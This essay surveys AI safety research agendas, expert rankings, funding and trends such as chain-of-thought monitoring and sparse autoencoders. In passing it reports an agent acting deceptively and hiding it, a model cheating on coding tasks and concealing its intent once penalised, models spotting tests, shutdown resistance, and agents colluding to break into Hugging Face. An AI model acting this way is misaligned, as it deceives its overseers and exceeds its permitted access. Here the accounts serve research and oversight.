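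*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) partly anticipated the method of training on human feedback that later became standard. In that method, people compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the system to satisfy the second model. The paper includes the central idea, training a model to predict the reward, and cites earlier work that used human judgements this way. But it lists this as one option among many, and the approach it calls "particularly promising" is a different one, in which a high-level agent sets tasks for lower-level agents.

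In 2024, Anwar and colleagues described training on feedback from people or other models as the primary method for making language models safer, but reported that a small amount of further training could undo its effects. Developers had adopted the method, but it left much of the original problem unsolved.

The best example of foresight is how Hendrycks and colleagues treated deception in 2021. They noted that simulated organisms had evolved to detect when researchers were testing them and "play dead", then behave differently afterwards, and argued that an AI trained to win human approval might likewise learn to deceive. Three years later, Anwar and colleagues cited an experiment in which an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 acted deceptively even after being told that the behaviour was illegal, then tried to hide it. Hendrycks and colleagues had also proposed screening models for hazardous abilities,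 and planting hidden behaviour in models to test whether detection methods could find it. Both became regular parts of safety research. The 2021 list was written by four people with no mandate from the field, which suggests that a list can be useful without broad agreement.

None of the first three scored lists gave a heading to interpretability, the attempt to find out how a network computes its answers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentioned "transparency" among related topics, with a handful of references, although Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, was already known for visualising what networks had learned. The 2024 list gave interpretability a chapter with 11 subsections, more than any other technical challenge.

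### Authors who did the work themselves

Some of the lists' successes came from the people who wrote them. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had a grant from a programme that FLI set up after its 2015 conference. That paper's discussion of how to train AI when feedback is scarce draws heavily on his earlier essay. In 2017, he, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about 900 human judgements of which of two video clips looked better. Developers later adapted this approach to language models.

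The 2016 list therefore gets credit for predicting work that two of its authors later did. Christiano would probably have done it anyway, since the idea came before the list. The list may have influenced readers more, but many of the people who responded early already knew it. For instance, Amodei and colleagues asked for simple test environments, and in 2017 a DeepMind team released a set called AI Safety Gridworlds. Three members of that team had commented on a draft of the 2016 paper.

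Anwar and colleagues hoped for influence that would be easier to measure. They wrote more than 200 research questions, each about the right size for a doctoral dissertation, mainly for researchers new to the field. Someone could search later dissertations for these questions and ask the students where they got their ideas. It is probably too late to use this method to tell whether the earlier lists predicted later research or influenced it.

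### Two bets by small groups

Meanwhile, individuals and small groups were choosing research directions of their own. Olah and a few colleagues at Google began by producing images that strongly activated particular parts of a network, to see what those parts responded to. He continued this work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he and others tried to trace how the parts work together. Other laboratories and many university groups joined in. The detailed study of a network's inner workings started very small, although interpretability also had institutional support from the American defence research agency DARPA, which began funding work on explainable AI in 2017.

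Interpretability research grew without a prominent place on any of the early lists, which suggests that leaving a topic off a list isn't enough to stifle it. But Olah had an employer willing to support the work, and a researcher who depended on a funder that followed the 2016 list might have had to give it up. Growth also doesn't prove that the research succeeded. Anwar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that tools for interpreting language models were either missing or unreliable, and that researchers' own tests often overstated how well the tools worked.

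The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit, focused on mathematics. Its researchers believed that nobody could make a very capable AI safe without a better theory of how a machine should reason and make decisions. One problem they studied was how an AI that can rewrite its own program could check that a new version's reasoning is reliable before switching to it. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved that a consistent formal system powerful enough to do arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that relies on formal proofs therefore has no straightforward way to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons as it does.

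Russell and colleagues included this problem in 2015, along with several others that MIRI was studying, such as how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. So a list that over 8,000 people supported included an unusual programme run by a handful of people. That programme later shrank, while interpretability, which the list left out, grew. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as "more philosophical" than their own and mostly not applied to modern systems. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues left out this kind of theory to focus on language models.

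MIRI's leaders did most to end the programme. In 2016 its researchers published a theoretical advance on how to reason about unproved claims, but developers of AI systems made little use of it. In 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that a newer set of research projects, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In 2024 the institute shifted its main effort to policy and public communication, and its team of mathematicians left. The leaders made this change mainly because they no longer expected safety research to succeed before dangerous AI arrived, so their decision does not show that the mathematics was a dead end.

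MIRI researchers helped to introduce the term *corrigible* for an AI that doesn't resist being corrected or switched off. They looked for a mathematical design that would guarantee this and did not find a satisfactory one. Researchers now test whether language models resist being shut down. MIRI helped to put that question on the agenda, but researchers now study it by quite different means.

Neglected bets therefore include both interpretability and MIRI's theory, but people are more likely to remember the ones that grew. Suppose researchers made 20 small bets in 2015, and two became large fields while 18 failed. If people ten years later remember both successes but only two of the failures, small bets will seem to succeed half the time instead of one time in ten. MIRI is unusual among the failures because it was already well known and announced its change of course. Most researchers who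 abandon an idea start working on something else without announcing it.

A fairer sample would start from a list made before the results were known, such as FLI's 2015 grants. FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects that year, under the programme that supported Christiano. An evaluator could trace all 37, including those nobody mentions any more, and compare them with rejected applications if FLI still has them.

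## AI safety rankings and consensus reports of 2025 and 2026

Small teams wrote most of the AI safety agendas published up to 2024. In 2025 and 2026, three groups consulted many more people. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed specialists about 105 areas of technical research, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi panel on the dangers of AI, and more than 100 people helped revise a list of research priorities at meetings in Singapore.

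### What 53 researchers put at the top

O'Brien and colleagues collected answers between December 2024 and March 2025. Each area's score was its importance multiplied by its tractability, with a maximum of 25. The table shows ten of the 76 areas that drew enough answers to rank, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Place | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
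| 2 | Testing whether models could help with weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 8 | Security when many agents interact | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 44 | Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
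| 45 | Designing AI systems whose safety someone can prove | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 60 | Tracing how the parts of a network work together | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 76 | Theory of how training finds its solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve testing for, detecting or monitoring harm, while the bottom three are theories of how neural networks learn. The survey's two-year horizon partly explains this, since a team can build a useful test in that time but few theories mature so fast.

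Access control, which mainly involves protecting a model's parameters from theft, tied for third in importance but ranked 44th overall because raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues put it first on a separate list of important problems that probably need more money and time. A funder with $100 million to spend over five years therefore shouldn't dismiss it because of its low overall rank.

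The wording of the questions also works against long shots. Suppose a respondent thinks $10 million has a 10 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough in some area and would otherwise produce nothing. They should disagree that the money "would lead to" significant advances, even if the breakthrough would be worth far more than $100 million. The cap of 5 on marks for importance adds to the problem.

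### How few opinions lie behind each place

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. If one had given it a 2, its average importance would have been 4 and its score 17.0 (4 × 4.25), level with the area in fifteenth place. Sixteen people rated the sixth-ranked area, finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured. Changing one of their importance ratings from 5 to 2 would lower its score from 18.59 to 17.80 and move it only to tenth.

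Chance could easily have reordered the top ten. Suppose individual marks typically differ from an area's average by about one point, which is between the spreads in the survey's most and least contested areas. With four raters per question, the averages would typically be off by half a point and the score by about three points. The first and tenth areas are only 3.25 points apart. The gap between first and last is more than 16 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

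However, different people rated the top and bottom areas. Respondents chose from 20 broad categories and saw only the areas within their choices. The tests for weapons, deception and hacking belong to one category and received three or four ratings each, so probably the same few people put all three in the top five. The bottom three areas also share a category and received three ratings each. Part of the gap may therefore exist because some raters were more generous than others.

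The general preference for evaluation has broader support. Only five areas drew 14 or more ratings. All five ranked in the top 25, and all involve evaluating models or studying misbehaviour in models built for that purpose. Respondents also did not simply promote their own fields, as the optimism of self-rated experts in other surveys might suggest they would. Those who rated theories of deep learning had chosen it as a category they knew, yet their average importance ratings for its areas were only 2.00 to 2.67.

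O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. They also warn that machine learning academics may have skewed the answers towards topics popular in that field, and that anonymity prevents anyone from checking whether respondents favoured their own work. They are less careful elsewhere. They say that the 15 areas they highlight averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two of them averaged below 4 for tractability. They also see a strong signal for funders in 52 of the 53 respondents giving at least one area 4 or more on both measures. This was easy to achieve, since each respondent needed only one such area among subjects they had picked themselves.

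### An area that divided its raters

Designing AI systems that can be mathematically proven to behave safely came 45th. Its 12 raters disagreed more than those of any other area. O'Brien and colleagues published averages and variances (a measure of spread) but not individual marks. Because the marks were whole numbers from 1 to 5, those two figures leave few possibilities. Seven or eight of the 12 raters must have given the area a 5 for importance, three or four a 1 or a 2, and none a 3. The same calculation for evaluation methods and metrics, which came 14th, shows that only four of its 14 raters gave it a 5 for importance, eight gave it a 4 and two gave it a 3.

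The area with more top marks for importance finished 31 places lower. We would expect this if averaging favours work that nobody dislikes over work that some experts think excellent. Split views on tractability also contributed, since five raters gave provable safety a 5 on that question and four gave it a 1 or a 2. The sceptics may be right, because nobody can yet write useful proofs about the behaviour of the largest models. But a funder who saw only the score would think the area was mediocre, although hardly any of the raters thought so.

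Research that traces how the parts of a network work together, an area Chris Olah helped to start, shows a similar split. It ranked 60th, with the second-largest disagreement in the survey.

### What the ranking left out

The 29 areas that drew too few ratings included everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as all research on systems other than language models. Some of these areas are neglected, such as the safety of emulated human brains. Others, such as fairness and privacy, have large research communities, but most of their specialists didn't answer. So a funder can't tell from a missing rank whether an area is neglected or the survey just failed to reach the people who work on it.

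The way O'Brien and colleagues recruited respondents made it hard to include new ideas. They first invited people who had written key papers in each area, then looked for other experts through further reading and recommendations. They had spread the invitations fairly evenly, but some categories drew few replies, so they invited another 45 people. If an idea has no key papers, there are no authors to invite, and the idea may not be on the list of 105 research directions at all. Respondents suggested 16 directions that the list had missed.

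Two of the dropped areas soon appeared among other experts' concerns. One was research on preventing AI from concentrating power, a danger the Delphi panel later placed among the five most severe. The other was testing how well AI systems can do AI research. In 2026, the Singapore contributors called for ways to measure how far companies have automated AI research.

### A ranking of dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for the Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79 per cent of the panel completed all three. Panellists rated only the risks they knew about, but each of the 24 risks had at least 34 raters, and one had 163, so a single unusual answer matters far less than in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues.

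For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies carry on as they are:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
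| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That number falls to five if governments and companies take pragmatic, affordable precautions. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The panel's 21 per cent is therefore the chance of any of these harms, not of a million deaths alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms may not be equally bad. They also warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

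The top five are practically tied for severity, and the order changes with the question. When all the panellists chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27 per cent. Relying too heavily on AI came eighth on that question but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues set a strict test for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, but not for consensus on severity. The study therefore shows the panel's average opinions but does not establish that its members agree on the order.

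Even a perfect ranking of risks would not be enough for a funder to decide which research to support. Suppose one risk is expected to cause 1,000 units of harm, and $10 million of research would prevent 1 per cent of it. Another is expected to cause 200 units, and the same money would prevent 10 per cent. Research on the second risk would prevent twice as much harm, even though the first is five times as severe.

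Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks would be easiest to reduce, and their comparison of two futures may not show this either. Precautions cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from about 22 per cent to 12 per cent, but they point out that the risks rated highest also had the most room to fall. Panellists may also have had different precautions in mind, including laws and company policies that have little to do with research. Competition between states and the concentration of power probably depend more on politics and economics than on technical safety research.

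A risk's rank also depends on how the organisers define the categories. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. One research project, such as better monitoring of agents, might reduce several of the 24 risks without being the main way to address any of them.

The panel's ratings of AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves might be harmed, show how a rating exercise can misrepresent an unfamiliar concern. Panellists had no natural way to rate it because the scale measured harm to people and institutions, and several explained that their marks reflected this difficulty. Saeri and colleagues left the topic out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. Organisers who had not collected written comments might have reported it as a low priority.

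### How the Singapore text came about

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) began as a draft by a planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song. They compiled it from the International AI Safety Report and 13 other sources, among them agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute. Participants then commented in writing and at a one-day meeting in April 2025, and the text went through several rounds of revision. The organisers wanted to capture points of broad agreement and do not describe holding a vote.

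For the 2026 update, the committee grew to 14, including all eight original members. They started from the previous year's text and again revised it in response to comments, with a two-day meeting in May. Reusing the text saves time, but it favors topics already included, because they stay unless somebody objects, while somebody has to argue for adding a new one.

The biggest change concerned societal resilience, which means preparing society for the accidents and misuse that developers fail to prevent. Examples include fixing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Resilience moved from a subsection of the area on controlling AI systems in 2025 to a fourth main area in 2026, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because the contributors judged that growing numbers of incidents had shown the limits of prevention. They also gave more attention to AI agents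 and to models whose parameters anyone can download, and added a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

The 2026 summary calls three groups of problems critical: growing misuse, the safety of downloadable models, and AI systems that resist testing or oversight. It also lists urgent research under seven headings for policymakers, such as cyber misuse and child safety. The contributors did not rank the topics. A funder can therefore see what they wanted to emphasise, but not how many of them would have chosen the same topics or what they would have given up to fund them.

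The committee removed very little from the agenda. Judging by the section headings, only metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable, was dropped without an obvious replacement. The main changes the committee lists are all additions. An agenda that mostly grows is a useful overview of the field, but it can't help a funder decide what to stop supporting.

The contributors also describe the strengths and weaknesses of most topics. They question whether detailed study of a network's inner workings offers practical advantages over simpler methods. They warn that techniques for supervising very capable AI could help companies build systems that people can't reliably monitor. These criticisms are substantial, but a reader can't tell which contributors hold them, or whether five or 80 do.

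Neglected, speculative research can fare better in an unranked list than in a ranking. Proving that systems are safe, which came 45th in the survey, has its own section, even though the contributors say current methods aren't practical for the most advanced systems. Another section covers using AI that doesn't pursue its own goals to check the actions of AI that does, an approach that Bengio has developed. Both ideas had well-placed supporters among the contributors or on the committee. Without a record of rejected suggestions, outsiders can't tell whether equally unusual ideas with less prominent supporters got a fair hearing.

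### Agreement that readers may count twice

Evaluation, interpretability and the monitoring of AI agents appear in several recent agendas, but the agreement is less broad than it looks because the organisers drew on many of the same documents. O'Brien and colleagues based their list of areas largely on the 2024 agenda by Usman Anwar and colleagues, and Anwar also advised them. The Singapore committee used the same agenda for its first draft, and also used a catalogue of AI risks by Peter Slattery and colleagues. The Delphi study, which Slattery helped to run, took its 24 categories from that catalogue. Bengio sat on the Singapore committee and chairs the report that was the committee's main source.

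Suppose any one group of experts has a 30 per cent chance of endorsing a poor topic. If four groups decide independently, the chance that all four endorse it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. If the other three copy the first, the chance is still 30 per cent. Real exercises fall in between, because respondents can give a borrowed topic low marks and participants can object to it. Both are less likely to notice topics that the original source left out.

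The overlap in participants seems to be a smaller problem. At least seven of the Delphi study's 272 participants also contributed to the 2025 Singapore text. Outsiders can't check the survey for overlap because its respondents were anonymous.

### What agreement between rivals is worth

The best argument for the *Singapore Consensus* is that it brought together people who rarely agree on anything in writing. The 2025 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from leading Chinese universities and laboratories. In 2026, employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group joined them. Contributors to the 2025 text spoke for themselves, so it committed no company or government to any action.

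The text is most useful where it identifies research that rivals can share without giving up a commercial or military advantage. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash damages confidence in flying generally. A good example of such research in the 2026 update is filters that keep child abuse images and instructions for biological weapons out of training data. No developer benefits from having this material, and the filters are easy to share.

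Officials in Washington and Beijing would probably both find it easier to cite a text their own researchers had helped write than a ranking from one foreign institute, even if the ranking were better. But rivals may have been able to agree on the text partly because it ranks nothing and rules out little, which also makes it weak guidance for a funder choosing between projects.

### An early test of the survey

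In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

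More than a year earlier, the survey's respondents had rated this kind of danger highly. Every area in O'Brien and colleagues' category for interactions between agents ranked in the top 30. Security among many agents ranked eighth, and preventing collusion and unplanned group behaviour ranked 17th. At most seven people rated each of these two areas, but the danger they were worried about was real.

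Access control also seems to fit the incident, though more loosely than its name suggests. It fits in that its raters thought it important but doubted that $10 million would bring much progress. But the description respondents saw was mainly about stopping outsiders from reaching a model's parameters, whereas the agents in July reached systems that were supposed to be closed to them. Isolating the computing environment, which ranked 23rd, is probably a closer match.

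The incident shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend, outside small experiments designed to provoke such cooperation. Anyone who had dismissed the possibility should now take it more seriously. But the incident does not show that research on interacting agents deserved eighth place rather than third or thirtieth. The importance question was about harm on the scale of 100 deaths or $10 billion, and a break-in at one company is smaller than that. The incident also does not show that another $10 million of research would have prevented it, since better use of existing security methods might have been enough.

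The survey's apparent success also depends on which areas we count as relevant. Six plausible choices are security among many agents, collusion, monitoring of agents, control of untrusted models, isolation of the computing environment, and tests of hacking ability. Four of these ranked in the top 15 of 76 areas, compared with about one expected by chance. If we add access control, data-centre security, threat detection, and preventing models from copying themselves to other systems, four of the ten ranked in the top 15, compared with about two expected by chance. That is still better than chance, but anyone choosing the areas now already knows the ranking and what happened.

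The incident is even less useful for judging the other two exercises. The Delphi panel did not rank interactions between agents among its five most severe risks, but it was assessing harm over five years, and one break-in can't show that its ranking was wrong. The Singapore contributors called for research on agents that work together, but their updated text is dated July 2026, the month of the attack, so it hardly counts as a forecast.

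A fairer test of the survey would use its predictions about tractability, which can be checked in early 2027. An evaluator could then see whether areas rated more tractable had made more progress, but only among areas that had received roughly the extra $10 million.

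## Where AI safety money and researchers have gone

Nobody publishes what each of the survey's 105 areas receives, but Coefficient Giving, the largest independent funder (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), publishes its totals. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

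Other funders are much smaller. The estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient gave 72 per cent, or $409 million (a figure that covers more kinds of work than the $351 million). For 2026 they add up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to 54 per cent, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, $200 million. These shares are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and they exclude what AI companies spend on their own research. Some funders also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

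Total funding is growing so fast that few lines of work need to lose money to crowding out, but people are scarcer. By a rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* puts the field's growth at about 20 per cent a year. If Coefficient's giving nearly triples while the number of researchers grows by a fifth, the money per researcher more than doubles. Coefficient reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that it has too few staff to assess more grants. A neglected line of work is therefore more likely to lose researchers or a grant-maker's attention than funding.

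### Papers and people by topic

The most detailed public count by topic is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of papers and blog posts from December 2024 to November 2025 by the research group Arb. Its companion website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, adds estimates of staff for many lines of work:

| Line of work | Papers and posts | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
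| Sparse coding (splitting a network's activity into readable parts) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 |
| Control of untrusted models | 22 | 5–50 |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | 17 | 10–100 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how concepts form) | 10 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 6 | 3 |
| Safety based on the brain's social instincts | 6 | 1–5 |
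| AI with quantitative safety guarantees | 5 | 10–100 |

Interpretability has about 200 entries and evaluation about 180, compared with 65 across the nine lines of research that Arb classes as theory. Eight of those nine have staff estimates, which total 14 to 73 people, while sparse coding alone has an estimated 50 to 100.

These numbers do not match the ranking by O'Brien and colleagues very well. Their respondents ranked research on how the parts of a network work together 60th out of 76 areas, yet reverse engineering is one of the largest categories in the catalogue. Testing whether AI models can help with weapons of mass destruction ranked second in the survey but has only six entries, although Arb left out most research on misuse. The survey appeared in May 2025, too late to influence much of this work, so the mismatch mainly shows that the field wasn't already following its experts'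 stated priorities.

Funders and respondents both favour evaluation, but the funding came first. Open Philanthropy asked for tests of AI agents in November 2023. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) cites an analysis in which 68 per cent of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. The respondents may have favoured evaluation partly because this money had already helped the field grow.

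Funding figures depend heavily on what they count, so people can find numbers to argue that alignment research is either underfunded or well funded. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counts only about $12 million from Coefficient for technical alignment and oversight, while Coefficient's own total for the same year, which includes security and recruitment, is $168 million.

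The paper counts also have weaknesses. Arb's team, whose work Coefficient funded, spent about two hours on each entry and acknowledges that it mostly captured work that is easy to describe and publish, so it probably undercounted neglected approaches. AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked approaches to alignment, complained that the titles listed under its entry did not exist. The catalogue grew from about 300 links in 2024 to 800 in 2025, partly because the team searched more thoroughly, so the increase doesn't show which topics grew.

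### What the calls for proposals drew on

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. According to *A Call for AI Safety Research* (Open Philanthropy, 2025), the funder drew up the list of areas with its own technical advisers, and the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Applications closed on 15 April, eleven days before the Singapore meeting and a few weeks before O'Brien and colleagues published, so neither group's list can have shaped the call.

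Open Philanthropy marked eight research areas as favourites, including tests of whether models only pretend to share their developers' goals and research on whether models hide meanings in their written reasoning. It set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk, more transparent kinds of network, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, and it encouraged applicants to avoid these three areas if they had a choice. Many neglected ideas would fall into one of the three, so a funder's preferences can put them at a disadvantage even without a consensus exercise. But the funder was more open to some theory than the survey's respondents were. It invited theoretical work on how training shapes a model's behaviour, which is close to the topic that came last in the survey.

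The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had more opportunity to use the Singapore list, because it launched a fund called the Alignment Project three months after the meeting. Instead, it chose areas that it thought safety researchers underrated. For other ideas, it referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier UK AISI agenda as one of its sources, so some influence ran the other way. The updated text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), came out after both calls had closed.

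However, some of the same people were involved in both the Singapore text and the British fund. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) lists seven advisers to the fund. Three of them, Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter and Buck Shlegeris, had contributed in Singapore. Staff from UK AISI and several of the fund's backers, including Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, had also contributed. If a fund and a consensus list favour the same topic, both may reflect the opinions of the same experts, even if the funder never read the list.

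UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project, which chose 60 in February 2026, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, for AI designed to have as few goals of its own as possible. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals, but few unusual ideas have an advocate as prominent as Bengio. By February the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, and its organisers planned another round for the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, so researchers who moved into these underrated areas can't count on more support from the same fund.

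The multi-agent funding call by Schmidt Sciences and its partners cites earlier agendas, so it is a better candidate for a case where such lists influenced funding. The call closed in August 2026, and Manifund found no announced winners by 1 November.

### A joint paper on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In July 2025, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They argued that models need to write down intermediate steps to solve some hard problems, so a person or a second AI can check those steps for signs of misbehaviour. But developers could lose this ability to check if they train models to produce reasoning that looks good, or build models that reason without words. Korbak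 and colleagues asked researchers to study what keeps reasoning readable, and asked developers to measure readability and consider it when training and releasing models.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers did some of the work requested in the joint paper by publishing 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Bowen Baker worked on both the evaluations and the joint paper, but he had already led an OpenAI study of the subject, published in March 2025, four months before the joint paper. In that study, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of its cheating on programming tasks, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. When the researchers penalised the model heavily for suspicious reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intentions.

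Other groups were working on the problem before July. Anthropic had reported that when one of its models used a hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Open Philanthropy had listed hidden meanings in written reasoning among its favourite topics in its call for proposals. So much of the later research would probably have happened without the joint paper.

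Arb's 17 entries on this topic include work from before and after July. An evaluator could sort them by date and compare them with entries on a similar topic that had no joint paper, such as detecting lies from a network's internal activity (11 entries). With so few papers, the comparison would reveal only a large effect.

The joint paper may have done more to change how developers train models. Penalising a model for embarrassing reasoning during training makes the product look better but makes its reasoning less useful for monitoring. A company may find it easier to avoid this if researchers at rival companies have publicly asked for the same restraint. However, the signatories couldn't commit their employers, and outsiders rarely see enough of a company's training methods to check whether it has held back.

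### The rush into sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability groups took up the same method without any organised exercise. A network's activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, and most of these numbers respond to several unrelated ideas. Suppose a tiny network uses two numbers to store three ideas: bridges as (1, 0), France as (0, 1) and anger as (−1, −1). The activity (2, 0) could mean bridges at strength 2, or it could mean bridges at 3, France at 1 and anger at 1, because both combinations add up to (2, 0).

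A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network whose training favours the simpler reading. It breaks the activity *x* into parts with strengths *f*, then rebuilds a copy *x̂* from those parts. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|f|, which is the error in the copy plus a penalty on the total strength of the parts. In the example, the penalty is 2λ for bridges alone and 5λ for the mixture. With a real network, researchers look at the texts that activate each part and try to work out what it represents.

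Sparse autoencoders spread quickly as a research method after researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published promising results in 2023. In May 2024, Anthropic found a part of one of its models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer. Two months later, Google DeepMind released more than 400 trained sparse autoencoders for anyone to use. A student could then write an interpretability paper without paying to train an autoencoder, which made the topic attractive whether or not it was the most important.

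In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activity, did better, especially on kinds of request that were not in its training data. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It later moved towards what *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) describes as using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems.

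The rest of the field kept using the method. Sparse coding has more entries in Arb's catalogue than any other kind of interpretability, though many of these projects must have begun before March. In September 2025, Anthropic used sparse features to examine whether a new model could detect that it was being tested. Google DeepMind released another set of trained autoencoders that December. By the end of 2025, researchers still used the method widely, but as one tool among several, and fewer expected it to fully explain what a network does.

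We can't tell from these events how much harm the crowding did. The 44 entries are about a fifth of all interpretability work in the catalogue, which is a lot for one method but doesn't look extreme. The correction came from a team already working on the method, which compared it with an alternative that takes fewer resources and published the result. Open Philanthropy had also asked for approaches beyond sparse autoencoders shortly before, so in this case a funder used its list to encourage work outside the trend.

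### Whether the field avoids hard problems

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on natural abstractions, argued in a December 2024 postmortem that the whole field has drifted towards easy problems. He compared it to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his account, newcomers choose problems on which they can make visible progress. Their results attract funding and more newcomers, who learn from them what alignment research looks like. After a few rounds, without any need for a collective decision, most people in the field work on tractable problems, even if solving those would do little to make a superintelligent AI safe.

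AE Studio found some of the same discontent when it surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers in 2024. Most doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human level. The survey doesn't show that they wanted more unusual work, because people can think a field is failing and still consider its main approaches the best available. AE Studio and Wentworth also both have a stake in the answer.

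Researchers who prefer experiments reply that theory has already been given a fair try, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's own leaders gave up on its mathematical programme. Tests on real models also expose mistakes sooner. Google DeepMind's team could discover within months that a popular tool did worse than a simple one, whereas a mistaken theory about future AI may go uncorrected for years because nothing contradicts it.

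That is a good argument for running experiments, but it doesn't show that experiments are enough, because a result from today's models may not hold for much more capable ones. Open Philanthropy warned in its own call for proposals that many current techniques would probably fail as AI advanced and that more fundamental research seemed necessary. It still set a high bar for new approaches to superintelligence, perhaps because it doubted that it would receive good proposals. The institute's mathematics was one programme with a small staff, so its failure is weak evidence about other kinds of theory.

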